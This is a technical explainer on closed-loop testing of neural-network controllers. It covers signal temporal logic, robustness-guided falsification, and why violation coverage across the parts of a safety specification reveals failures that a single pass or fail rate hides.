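# Testing neural-network controllers in closed loop: measuring which parts of a safety specification have been violated

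## Closed-loop tests, safety specifications and the search for violations

Closed-loop testing runs a controller together with the physical system it controls, usually in simulation, and checks the resulting behaviour against a written safety specification. Engineers use it to test the neural networks that now steer cars and help to fly aircraft. A safety specification usually joins several requirements with "and". For example, a car must keep roughly to the direction of the road and stay near the middle. A run that breaks any one requirement violates the whole specification, so a test campaign can produce hundreds of violations of the same kind while other requirements are never broken, either because the controller meets them or because no test seriously challenged them. Violation coverage can reveal this by measuring the share of requirements that at least one test run has violated.

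### The loop and the running example

The example, from *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is a simulated self-driving car. The car moves at constant speed along a road with a canal on either side. Its state consists of its heading angle, measured from the road's centreline, and the distance from the centreline to the front of the car.

The car and the road together form the plant, the physical system, real or simulated, that a controller acts on. The controller is the program that chooses the actions, here a neural network that learned to steer by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each time step, it takes the two state numbers as input and outputs a steering signal between -10 and 10. The plant then moves to a new state, which becomes the controller's next input. Returning the state to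 the controller is called feedback, and it makes the controller and plant a closed loop. A run lasts 200 time steps, and the record of its states is called a trace.

The car is safe if, at each of the 200 steps, its heading is within 90 degrees of the centreline and it is less than 2.0 metres from the centreline on either side. This is a toy example, since real driving networks work from camera images and face other traffic, but having only two variables makes it easy to see which requirement a run has broken.

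### How harmless errors add up

An open-loop test is simpler. The tester feeds recorded situations to the network and compares its action in each one with the correct action. A mistake slightly lowers the network's measured accuracy but doesn't affect the situations that follow, because they are already recorded. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests as scoring a driving system on the states an expert driver reached, and closed-loop tests as scoring it on the states the system itself reaches.

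Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that a steering error of 2.5 degrees lasting 2.7 seconds takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about one metre off centre. By the same arithmetic, a one-degree error that always falls on the same side moves the car about 15 centimetres every second, so it is a metre and a half off centre after ten seconds even though no single steering decision looks bad.

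They then ran three publicly available steering networks through 90 simulated scenarios and scored each run in both open loop and closed loop. In one scenario the steering error stayed under one degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. With limits of 2.5 degrees of average error in open loop and a departure of about a metre in closed loop, the two tests disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 percent of the scenarios for the three networks. In almost all of these cases, the network passed in open loop and failed in closed loop. Each network failed at least three quarters of the scenarios it had passed in open loop (40 of 53, 57 of 75 and 53 of 66). The reverse happened twice, both times close to the threshold and on a short road. These networks date from a 2016 competition and failed most of the closed-loop scenarios, so the percentages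 are a poor guide to current systems, but the way the errors build up does not depend on the networks being weak.

Evidence from newer driving systems is thinner and more mixed. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compiled published scores for systems that other researchers had tested in both open and closed loop. Across seven systems, path error, the distance between the planned path and the reference path, had a rank correlation of -0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few data points. The system with the smallest path error had the second-lowest driving score. Open-loop scores that check for collisions and for leaving the road predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. A well-designed open-loop test can therefore be useful, although one system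 ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study controllers that learn only by copying an expert's recorded runs. They prove that if such a controller is smooth and deterministic, its error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even in a plant where disturbances die out by themselves. Sufficiently varied recordings avoid the problem, and the theorem does not cover the running example, whose controller learned by acting in the loop. Feedback can also cancel errors, as when a controller steers back whenever the car is off centre. Whether errors cancel or accumulate depends on the controller and plant together, so the tester has to run them together to find out. Software-testing researchers call this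 online testing. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, argue for it because small errors accumulate into violations that offline tests often miss.

### Writing the requirements down

Requirements must be written so that a computer can check them against thousands of traces. They are usually written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how numerical signals must behave over time. The simplest STL formulas are comparisons such as "speed is below 120", and larger formulas are built from these using a few operators.

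In STL, "always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of a time window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. "And" requires both of the formulas it joins to hold. The driving requirement in STL is "always, from step 0 to step 200, the heading is within 90 degrees and the distance is below 2.0 metres".

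"Implies" expresses a conditional requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly competition between testing tools, includes a benchmark of a car with an automatic transmission. One of the benchmark's rules is that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for the first 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run in which the engine speed goes above 3,000 during those 30 seconds satisfies the rule at any road speed, because the "if" condition is false.

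### Robustness: how close a run came

A yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one, so it can't guide a search. A car that stays within ten centimetres of the centreline and a car that comes within a centimetre of the canal both pass, but a tester looking for violations should start near the second. STL therefore also has a quantitative interpretation, which assigns a number called robustness to a formula and a trace. Robustness is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

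Shi and colleagues illustrate robustness with a variable that must always stay below 1.0 and a trace of two points, with values 0.5 and 1.2. The first point is 0.5 below the limit, so its margin is 0.5. The second is 0.2 above, so its margin is -0.2. Because the variable must stay below the limit at every point, the robustness of the trace is the smaller margin, -0.2.

Every operator has a rule of this kind.

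| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A comparison, such as "speed is below 120" | The margin: 120 minus the speed |
| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two robustness values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A in the time window |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A in the time window |
| A implies B | The larger of "not A" and B |

The time window is part of the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows two runs of the transmission benchmark under the rule that speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 within the window and satisfies the rule with a robustness of +0.42, although the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. The other reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second and violates the rule, with a robustness of -0.21.

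The robustness of a conjunction ("and") is the minimum of the robustness values of its parts. Suppose that in one run of the self-driving car, the heading never exceeds 40 degrees and the distance never exceeds 1.7 metres. The heading has a margin of 50 degrees and the distance a margin of 0.3 metres, so the run's robustness is 0.3. If the heading had reached 80 degrees, the robustness would still be 0.3, an effect that researchers call masking. Taking the minimum also compares degrees directly with metres, without correcting for the units.

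### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the search for an input whose trace violates the specification. Since a violation means negative robustness, the search tries to minimise robustness and stops as soon as it drops below zero. In the driving benchmark, the input is the car's starting state. In the transmission benchmark, it is the throttle and brake signals over time, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reduce to seven throttle settings and three brake settings, with interpolation in between.

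Robustness is hard to minimise because the minima and maxima in its definition make it non-smooth, with many local minima, and the simulator usually provides no gradients. The tools therefore treat the controller and plant as a black box, trying inputs and observing the outputs. Simulated annealing is a common method, and the version in Shi and colleagues works as follows.

1. Draw an input at random from the permitted range.
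2. Run the closed loop on it and compute the robustness of the trace. If the value is negative, report the input and stop.
3. Perturb the input, run the loop again and compute the new robustness. If the value is negative, report the new input and stop.
4. Otherwise compare the two values. If the new one is lower, keep the new input. If it is higher by an amount Δ, keep the new input anyway with probability e^(-Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
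5. Lower the temperature and go back to step 3. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from step 1, until the budget of attempts or time runs out.

Step 4 lets the search escape valleys. A search that accepted only improvements would get stuck in the nearest one, even if robustness at the bottom was still positive. If a perturbation raises robustness by 0.1, the search accepts it about 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 37 percent at 0.1, and almost never at 0.01. The search therefore explores widely at first and settles as the temperature falls.

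Each pass from step 1 is one search attempt. Shi and colleagues allowed 100 rounds per attempt and gave each tool either 50 attempts or ten minutes. Running the loop takes most of the time. When they applied PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, to the self-driving car, executing the neural network took 79 percent of the total time. Their own tool, Synthify, does most of its searching with a linear formula that is faster to compute than the network, then runs the network to confirm what it finds.

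### Two different rates

Testers use the word "rate" for two quantities that have little to do with each other.

The failure rate is the share of runs, drawn at random from a stated distribution, that violate the specification. It estimates what Corso and colleagues define as the probability of a violation when disturbances occur as often as a model of the environment predicts. The failure rate depends on the controller, the plant and the distribution, so it changes with the choice of starting states.

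The falsification success rate is the share of search attempts that find at least one violation. One attempt may contain a hundred runs, each chosen using the results of earlier runs, so the rate depends on the search method and its budget as well as the controller.

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the self-driving car first appeared, counts how many of 1,000 simulated runs were unsafe. Shi and colleagues reused eight of its systems to measure the success rates of the two search tools.

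| Benchmark | Unsafe runs out of 1,000 | Successful attempts, PSY-TaLiRo | Successful attempts, Synthify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | 61 | 96.2% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 0% | 100% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 42.0% | 100% |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 0% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 371 | 99.0% | 100% |

About 6 percent of the runs in the older experiment were unsafe, so 96.2 percent is not the self-driving car's failure rate. The two figures are compatible because, if 6.1 percent of random runs are violations, a set of 100 random runs will include at least one violation 99.8 percent of the time.

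The lane-keeping row is stranger, because at a violation rate of 3.6 percent, a hundred random draws should find a violation in about 97 percent of attempts, yet PSY-TaLiRo never found one. Different set-ups are probably part of the explanation. The 2019 runs lasted 5,000 steps and the later ones 300, so a car that drifts slowly has much less time to leave its lane. For the self-driving car, the two works even list different numbers of state variables, so ratios between the columns would be misleading. But Synthify found lane-keeping violations within 300 steps in every attempt, so violations did exist and PSY-TaLiRo's search missed them.

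The 2026 competition gives a cleaner comparison because the tools are tested on the same plant and the same rule. Each tool gets ten attempts per rule, most of them limited to 1,500 simulations. One rule requires the transmission car to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. When each tool chose its own input signals, Khandait and colleagues report that random search found no violation of this rule in ten attempts. ForeSee succeeded in eight attempts and Part-X in all ten, after 35 simulations on average for Part-X. Part-X also estimates how much of the space of possible inputs leads to a violation, and here its upper bound was about 0.07 percent.

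In the violating run from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the throttle is fully open at all seven settings and the brake is off, yet the car exceeds the limit by only 0.2. Random search found no violation because seven random throttle settings are almost never all near the maximum. Their search tool gives a large language model the names of the signals and asks it for inputs. On six of the 21 specifications they tried, the model typically found a violation in the first simulation. Such a tool can succeed in every search even when the car violates the specification in fewer than one in a thousand random runs.

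## What a single pass or fail rate leaves out

Suppose a tester runs two controllers for the same car through 1,000 random runs each. The specification has four requirements: stay in the lane, keep a safe gap, obey the speed limit and don't brake too hard. Both controllers violate the specification in 40 runs, so both have a failure rate of 4 percent. Controller A leaves the lane in all 40 of its failed runs. Controller B leaves the lane in ten, follows too closely in another ten, speeds in another ten and brakes too hard in the remaining ten.

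If the four kinds of violation are equally serious, a passenger has no reason to prefer either car, but the repair work is different for each. Controller A has one known problem with 40 recorded examples, and a successful repair brings the observed failure rate to zero. Controller B has up to four problems, with ten examples of each kind of violation, and fixing its lane departures only lowers the rate from 4 percent to 3. The four kinds may share a cause, but engineers can't look for it until they have separated the violations by kind.

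The repairs also take different amounts of testing to confirm. Before its repair, controller A had only a 1.7 percent chance of completing 100 random runs without a lane departure, so 100 such runs after the repair are good evidence that it worked. Controller B had a 37 percent chance before its repair, so an engineer needs about 400 such runs for equally strong evidence.

The failure rate can also stay the same while a controller's behaviour changes. If retraining stops controller A from leaving the lane but makes it follow too closely in 40 runs out of 1,000, its failure rate is still 4 percent. Violation coverage wouldn't reveal the change either, because the controller violates one of the four parts both before and after retraining. A team needs the list of violated parts to see the change.

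### High success rates, low coverage

The clearest measurements come from the comparison of Synthify and PSY-TaLiRo. It measures searches for violations instead of random runs, so its single figure is the falsification success rate. This rate has the same weakness as the failure rate, because an attempt counts as a success whichever part of the specification it violates.

In the January 2025 version of their study, Shi and colleagues gave each tool 50 search attempts on each of eight simulated control systems and repeated the experiment ten times. Besides the cars and the oscillator, the systems include a pendulum, a quadcopter and a cart that balances a pole (CartPole). Upper and lower limits count as separate parts of a specification, so the self-driving car's specification has four parts, two for its heading and two for its distance from the centreline. Synthify's success rate was 100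 percent on every system.

| System | Parts | PSY-TaLiRo success rate | PSY-TaLiRo coverage | Synthify coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 99.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 96.2% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Four-car platoon | 14 | 42.0% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Pendulum | 4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Eight-car platoon | 30 | 0% | 0% | 81.0% |
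| Oscillator | 1 | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

On CartPole, PSY-TaLiRo found a violation in 499 of its 500 attempts, but on average a set of 50 attempts found violations of only half of the eight limits. On the self-driving car, it found violations of only the two heading limits. That specification is meant to keep the car out of the canals, yet about 48 successful attempts out of 50 produced no example of the car straying 2.0 metres from the centreline, although Synthify did find such runs.

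The gap between success rate and coverage is widest for the four-car platoon. The tool succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts (42 percent), but it found violations of only one of the specification's 14 parts (7.1 percent). Synthify found violations of between ten and eleven parts on average. An engineer who saw only the success rate might overestimate how well the tool had explored the platoon's failures.

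Finding more violations did not increase coverage, and neither did a higher success rate. When Shi and colleagues replaced the 50 attempts with a ten-minute limit, PSY-TaLiRo's count on CartPole doubled to about 100 violations, but they report the same coverage under both budgets. On a larger network for the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in every attempt but violated only half of the parts. Its success rate was also 100 percent and its coverage 50 percent under a more forgiving rule, which lets the car exceed its limits as long as it returns to them within 20 time steps.

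Only the top four rows of the table illustrate this point. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations on the pendulum, lane keeping and the eight-car platoon, so its success rate already showed the problem. The oscillator's specification has only one part, so any violation gives full coverage. Average coverage, 35.3 percent for PSY-TaLiRo and 83.9 percent for Synthify, therefore reflects two weaknesses, finding no violations on some systems and finding the same ones repeatedly on others.

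### Same success rate, half the coverage

Shi and colleagues separated the two with an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a tool and measure what changes. Synthify normally aims each search at one part of the specification. They switched this off, so it searched for violations of the whole specification at once. They also tested Synthify without the fast linear formula that stands in for the neural network, and without the step that corrects the formula when it produces a false alarm.

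| Version of Synthify | Success rate | Time for 50 attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 97.0 s | 83.9% |
| Without correction of the formula | 87.5% | 94.5 s | 71.4% |
| Without the formula | 51.7% | 781.3 s | 53.1% |
| Without aiming at single parts | 100% | 78.1 s | 46.0% |

When Synthify doesn't target individual parts of the specification, it still succeeds in every attempt and takes about a fifth less time, but its average coverage falls from 83.9 to 46.0 percent. Anyone choosing between the two versions by success rate and speed would pick the one that misses, on average, more than half of the parts.

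The version without the formula succeeds less often than the version that doesn't aim at single parts and takes ten times as long, but its coverage is higher. It succeeds in about half of its attempts and reaches 53.1 percent coverage.

These are averages over eight systems. Shi and colleagues don't break the ablation down by system, so a few systems may account for most of the fall. The systems are small and simulated, and their networks have between 440 and 1,200 neurons and take at most 18 numbers as input. Shi and colleagues name image inputs as the main obstacle to extending their method. They also tuned one of Synthify's search settings on the same eight systems, which probably inflates its measured coverage.

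The comparison includes only one other tool, PSY-TaLiRo, running simulated annealing. Shi and colleagues chose it partly because it had won a prize at the 2022 falsification competition. They left out several tools written for MATLAB because differences between programming languages could distort the results. PSY-TaLiRo's entry in the 2026 competition uses other search methods, so its coverage figures here are for only one configuration.

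The choice of systems matters more, because all the evidence comes from controllers already known to fail. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* provided fifteen systems, and Shi and colleagues excluded seven that had never violated their specifications in the 2019 experiments. It is therefore unknown how far success rate and coverage diverge for a controller that fails very rarely, which is the kind a tester would hope to have just before release. But CartPole and the self-driving car are clear enough cases to establish that a high success rate does not imply high coverage.

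### Scoring tools on the first violation

Most comparisons of falsification tools still don't measure coverage. According to Khandait and colleagues, the 2026 competition scores each tool by how many of its ten attempts find a violation, and by the mean and median number of simulations the successful attempts needed to find the first one.

The organisers anticipated part of the problem. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) introduced three requirements that join several rules with "and", to test how tools handle "multiple—possibly competing—ways" of violating a requirement. But the scoring didn't change, so a tool can get full marks by violating the easiest rule every time. All three requirements are still in the competition.

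One of the specifications combines three rules for the transmission car, all of which apply when engine speed is low but set different speed limits. The table gives the 2026 results for random search and for FalCAuN, a tool that learns a simplified model of the system and searches it for violations.

| Rule | Random search, successes | Random search, mean simulations | FalCAuN, successes |
|---|---|---|---|
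| Below 35 for 4 seconds | 10 of 10 | 74.4 | 10 of 10 |
| Below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 of 10 | 251.3 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 65 for 20 seconds | 10 of 10 | 185.2 | 10 of 10 |
| All three joined with "and" | 10 of 10 | 58.8 | 10 of 10 |

For random search, the joint requirement is easier to violate than any of its parts. Finding a violation takes 58.8 simulations on average for the joint requirement and 251.3 for the middle rule alone. Each additional rule gives a random input another way to fail, so a stricter specification can make a testing tool look better.

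FalCAuN has a perfect score on the joint requirement, although it never violated the middle rule when that rule was its only target. Random search violated the middle rule in every attempt, so violations can be found. FalCAuN may have missed them because it tries only three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100), while another team in the competition steered its search towards an average throttle of about 45 percent for these rules.

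FalCAuN's result of 0 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it appears. On each of the other three requirements in the table, its mean number of simulations equals its median, which suggests that its ten attempts were the same search repeated. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for these requirements that are the same to the last digit, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation.

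Most of the competition's requirements have their own row in the results, so readers can see which ones a tool never violated. This information is lost only where several rules share one score. After finding a violation, one of PSY-TaLiRo's search methods drops the violated requirement and uses the rest of its budget on the others.

Newer tools also stop at the first violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented one in September 2026, LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model to search for violations. They rank tools by the number of successful attempts and break ties by the mean number of simulations. Compared with the 2025 competition results, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 specifications, including two ties, and found no violation on four. It had a budget of only 100 simulations per attempt, against 1,500 for the other tools, so its success rate may be an underestimate.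 It found a violation of the joint transmission requirement after 3.1 simulations on average, which is impressive, but this result doesn't show which of the three speed limits the car broke.

A tool described as using "coverage" does not necessarily test every requirement. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI as the first coverage-guided falsification method for neural-network controllers. FalsifyAI uses coverage to choose promising inputs, then modifies them to reduce robustness. This spreads the search over more kinds of behaviour, but it is not aimed at violating each part of the specification.

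Scoring on the first violation is practical because some of the models that falsification tools target take hours to simulate once. Ernst and colleagues count simulations instead of minutes because the teams ran their tools on different computers. The number of simulations before the first violation is the right measure for comparing search algorithms on a single requirement, where coverage would add nothing.

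A single pass or fail rate is also the right measure when one violation is enough to decide the matter. If a company will not release a controller with any known violation, the first one blocks the release and a second does not change that decision. Likewise, one violation refutes a claim that a controller always meets its specification.

During development, a team can repair each violation as it appears and then search again, and finding the first violation quickly shortens every round. Controller B would need up to four rounds of retraining and retesting, though, and after the first search the team would not know how many were left.

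## Splitting a safety specification into parts that can be counted

A team needs a list of its requirements to tell how many kinds of violation it has yet to find, and many teams start with one. *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* (2022) describes two standard ways to test a system that has several requirements. The tester can falsify the requirements one by one, or join them with "and" and falsify the combined formula. A tester who receives only the combined formula has to recover the list from it.

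### From one formula to a list

"Always (A and B)" means the same as "(always A) and (always B)" over the same time window. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, use this equivalence in both directions to simplify sets of requirements. The equivalence splits the self-driving rule into two parts, one for the car's heading and one for its distance from the centreline.

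Each of these parts limits an absolute value. Distance is positive on one side of the centreline and negative on the other, so "within 2.0 metres" combines an upper limit with a lower one. Splitting both absolute values gives the four parts that Shi and colleagues count:

1. The heading always stays above -90 degrees.
2. The heading always stays below 90 degrees.
3. The distance always stays above -2.0 metres.
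4. The distance always stays below 2.0 metres.

With either split, a run violates the whole rule exactly when it violates at least one part, and the run has the same robustness under both.

Whether two parts or four is the right number therefore depends on what the engineers want to tell apart, not on logic alone. If the road had a canal on one side and a field on the other, the two distance limits would guard against different hazards. Even with a canal on both sides, a controller that only drifts left probably has a different fault from one that drifts both ways.

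Even when engineers write requirements as a list from the start, it can be unclear how many parts to count. In *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables*, Formica, George and colleagues (2025) test control software against tables in which each numbered row gives a precondition and what must hold whenever it is true. One row, for a steam condenser, requires the pressure to be above 87 and below 87.5 between the 30th and 35th seconds. A tester could count this row as one part or count each limit separately.

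### The same runs, different coverage

PSY-TaLiRo's searches on the self-driving car found violations of both heading limits but of neither distance limit. The table gives the coverage of these results under five logically equivalent lists.

| List | Parts violated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule as one part | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Heading and distance | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| All four limits | 2 of 4 | 50% |
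| Heading as one part, distance as two | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Heading as two parts, distance as one | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Counting four parts instead of two gives the same coverage here only because the searches violated both heading limits. Shi and colleagues also ran Synthify on the car with different search settings. With some settings, the searches violated one of the four limits, which is 25 percent coverage, or 50 percent if heading and distance are the only parts. With others, they violated three, which is 75 percent coverage with four parts but 100 percent with two, because any three of the limits include at least one on heading and one on distance.

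The four-car platoon has 14 limits on seven variables. PSY-TaLiRo violated one limit, so its coverage would double from 7.1 to 14.3 percent if each variable counted as a single part. CartPole has eight limits on four variables, and PSY-TaLiRo violated four of them. Its coverage by variable can't be calculated from that count, because the four limits could belong to as few as two variables or to all four, so the figure could stay at 50 percent or rise to as much as 100. Comparing two coverage figures therefore requires the names of the violated parts as well as the percentages.

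A tester can also raise the figure on purpose, by splitting the parts that the runs violated and merging the others. Time windows are easy to split. Melani and colleagues split an "always" over steps 10 to 60 into one over steps 10 to 25 and another over steps 26 to 60, which is a valid step in a proof. Suppose a tester halves the window of each heading limit, and the runs violate each limit in both halves. The tester can then report four violated parts out of six, or 67 percent. With ten windows per limit, the figure could reach 20 out of 22, or 91 percent, although no run has yet taken the car 2.0 metres from the centreline.

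Adding requirements that are already implied has the same effect. *STLSat* (2026), which presents a method for checking STL formulas automatically, defines a requirement as redundant if the others entail it. For example, a rule that the heading must stay within 95 degrees is redundant if there is already a 90-degree rule. But if some runs exceed 95 degrees in each direction, adding the new limits, one for each direction, raises coverage from two out of four to four out of six.

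Aviation software has a similar problem with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure that certification of highly critical flight software depends on. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a program's logical decisions can independently affect the outcome. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) produced two equivalent versions of each of four real avionics systems, one with long logical expressions and one that broke them into simple steps with intermediate variables. Tests written to satisfy MC/DC on the simple version achieved only 13 to 68 percent coverage on the complex version, where they also found 18 to 99 percent fewer faults than tests written for that version.

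Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on the complex version, because that version is harder to satisfy. Safety specifications have no equivalent advice, since a longer list of parts can raise or lower the figure.

### Deriving the ways to violate a rule

Rules that contain "or", "implies" or "eventually" are harder to split. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022), a tool that tests driving software against traffic laws, handles them by listing the ways a trace could violate the formula. It then searches for a run that matches each of these violation patterns. Coverage is the share of patterns that at least one run has matched.

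The tool derives the patterns by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards. For each part, it lists the ways to violate it and the ways to satisfy it. It needs both lists because negating a part swaps them.

| Formula | Ways to violate it | Ways to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison | The comparison is false | The comparison is true |
| Not A | Each way to satisfy A | Each way to violate A |
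| A and B | Each way to violate A, and each way to violate B | Each way to satisfy A combined with each way to satisfy B |
| A or B | Each way to violate A combined with each way to violate B | Each way to satisfy A, and each way to satisfy B |
| Always A | One way to violate A, at some moment | One way to satisfy A, at every moment |
| Eventually A | One way to violate A, at every moment | One way to satisfy A, at some moment |
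| A implies B | Each way to satisfy A combined with each way to violate B | Each way to violate A, and each way to satisfy B |

The last row follows from the others, because "A implies B" means "not A, or B". The published rule for violating "A and B" has a misprint that takes the union of A's patterns with themselves and leaves out B. The rule should take the union of A's patterns and B's patterns. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, gives it in that form.

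If A can be violated in three ways and B in two, "A and B" has five violation patterns, because violating either part is enough. "A or B" has six, because both parts must be violated and each way of violating A can occur with each way of violating B. The 24 Chinese traffic laws that Sun and colleagues tested have 82 patterns in total.

The paper's worked example is "always ((a or b) implies c)". If a means "the light is red", b means "a pedestrian is crossing" and c means "the car is stationary", then the car must be stationary whenever the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing.

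1. Rewrite the implication, which gives "always (not (a or b), or c)".
2. List the ways to satisfy "a or b". There are two, a and b.
3. Apply "not". The two ways to satisfy "a or b" become the two ways to violate "not (a or b)".
4. Apply the remaining "or", which combines each of them with the only way to violate c. This gives "a and not c" and "b and not c".
5. Apply "always", which requires the violation to happen at some moment. The patterns are "at some moment, a and not c" and "at some moment, b and not c".

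In the first pattern the car moves while the light is red, and in the second it moves while a pedestrian is crossing. If the car drives through a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, that run matches both patterns and coverage is 100 percent, but the tester still doesn't know whether the car would stop for a pedestrian when the light is green.

### Violations that match no pattern

Sun and colleagues prove that every trace that matches a pattern violates the formula. They don't claim that every violation matches some pattern, and for some formulas that is false.

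"Eventually (A and B)" is the simplest case. Suppose a delivery drone must at some moment be both within one metre of its landing pad and flying slower than 0.5 metres per second. In one run it hovers three metres from the pad, then crosses the middle of it at two metres per second. The table gives the margins at those two moments, and the last column gives the larger of the two, which is the robustness of "eventually".

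| Condition | Hovering | Crossing the pad | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 metre of the pad | -2 | +1 | +1 |
| Slower than 0.5 m/s | +0.5 | -1.5 | +0.5 |
| Both at once | -2 | -1.5 | -1.5 |

The drone has violated its requirement, because it was never close and slow at the same moment. But if a tester splits the requirement into "eventually close" and "eventually slow", the run satisfies both parts. LawBreaker's rules give the patterns "never close" and "never slow", and the run matches neither, so coverage would still be zero after a thousand violations like this one.

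The rule can miss violations when "eventually" applies to a condition that a trace can violate in more than one way. It covers only a single kind of violation that lasts for the whole window, whereas the drone switches from one kind to another. "Always" inside a "not" causes the same problem. Formulas that contain only comparisons, "and", "or" and an outer "always" do not have this problem, so the four-part list for the self-driving car is complete.

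Shi and colleagues also tried two more complicated rules on that car. The first is the forgiving rule that gives the car 20 steps to get back within all of its limits. The obvious list again has four parts, each allowing the car to exceed one limit for up to 20 steps. Suppose the car spends ten steps more than 2.0 metres from the centreline with an acceptable heading, then comes back within 2.0 metres but spends the next 11 steps with its heading beyond 90 degrees. It has violated the rule, because it has been outside one limit or the other for 21 consecutive steps. But if it stays within its limits for the rest of the run, it hasn't violated any of the four parts.

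Only the split between heading and distance loses violations here. Splitting the distance limit into left and right loses none, provided that the time steps are short enough to record the car in the permitted strip, which it must cross to get from more than 2.0 metres on one side to more than 2.0 metres on the other.

Whenever the car is more than 2.0 metres from the centreline, the second rule requires it to be back within 2.0 metres in the next 20 steps. LawBreaker's rules give four patterns, because they combine two ways to be too far out (left or right) with two ways to stay there. Two of these patterns are impossible because the car would have to be too far left and too far right at the same step, so coverage on this list cannot exceed 50 percent.

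Shi and colleagues report 100 percent coverage on each rule for Synthify and 50 percent for PSY-TaLiRo, so they can't have counted all four patterns for the second rule. Counting only two, staying out on the left and staying out on the right, would fit these figures, but their article doesn't list the parts they counted for either rule. If they used the obvious four parts for the first rule, we can't tell from Synthify's 100 percent whether it found any violations that mix heading and distance.

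### Making a usable list

Writing the list before the first test and then leaving it unchanged is the best protection against choosing requirements that inflate coverage. Numbered requirements, like the table rows that Formica and colleagues use, make later changes easy to spot. If testing reveals a missing requirement, as it sometimes will, the team should add it and report coverage on both the old and new lists.

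The team should check the list for contradictions before finalizing it. Melani and colleagues give an example from a railway system, with two requirements on an angle. Under the first, for every step from 3 to 50, the angle must reach at least 80 at some point between 5 and 20 steps later. Under the second, if the angle is at least 80 at any step from 10 to 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later. No signal can satisfy both, but their proof of this takes a page of algebra. Every controller would violate at least one of the two, so testers would learn nothing about the controller from that violation.

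Software can do this check. According to *STLSat*, automated tools decide in seconds whether a set of requirements is consistent, and some can identify conflicting requirements. The same kind of tool can find impossible patterns, such as the two in the rule about returning to the road, and the team can remove them. These tools analyze only the formulas, not whether the plant could produce a signal that matches a pattern, so a part may remain on the list although no test could violate it.

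During testing, the team should evaluate both the original formula and its parts on every run. If a run violates the formula but none of the parts, the parts don't cover everything the formula requires. The simplest fix is to split less, for example by keeping "eventually (A and B)" as a single part.

Hazards of different severity need separate figures because a single figure can mislead, as the Chinese rule for yellow lights shows. In Sun and colleagues' formalisation, a car that has reached the stop line, or whose lane number is zero (presumably because it is already in the junction), must start moving within two time steps. A car a short distance before the line must almost stop within three time steps. Under LawBreaker's rules, the first requirement produces two patterns because it contains an "or", and the second produces one.

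Two of the three patterns therefore involve hesitating, and only one involves rushing the light. Sun and colleagues regard hesitation as mainly inefficient and rushing as "quite dangerous". Yet a test campaign that found only the two kinds of hesitation would have 67 percent coverage, while one that found only rushing would have 33 percent. Hesitating and rushing overlap somewhat, because in one of their runs the car hesitated for so long that it crossed the junction on red. That run also violated the red-light rule, so a team that lists this rule among the serious hazards would still count the run there.

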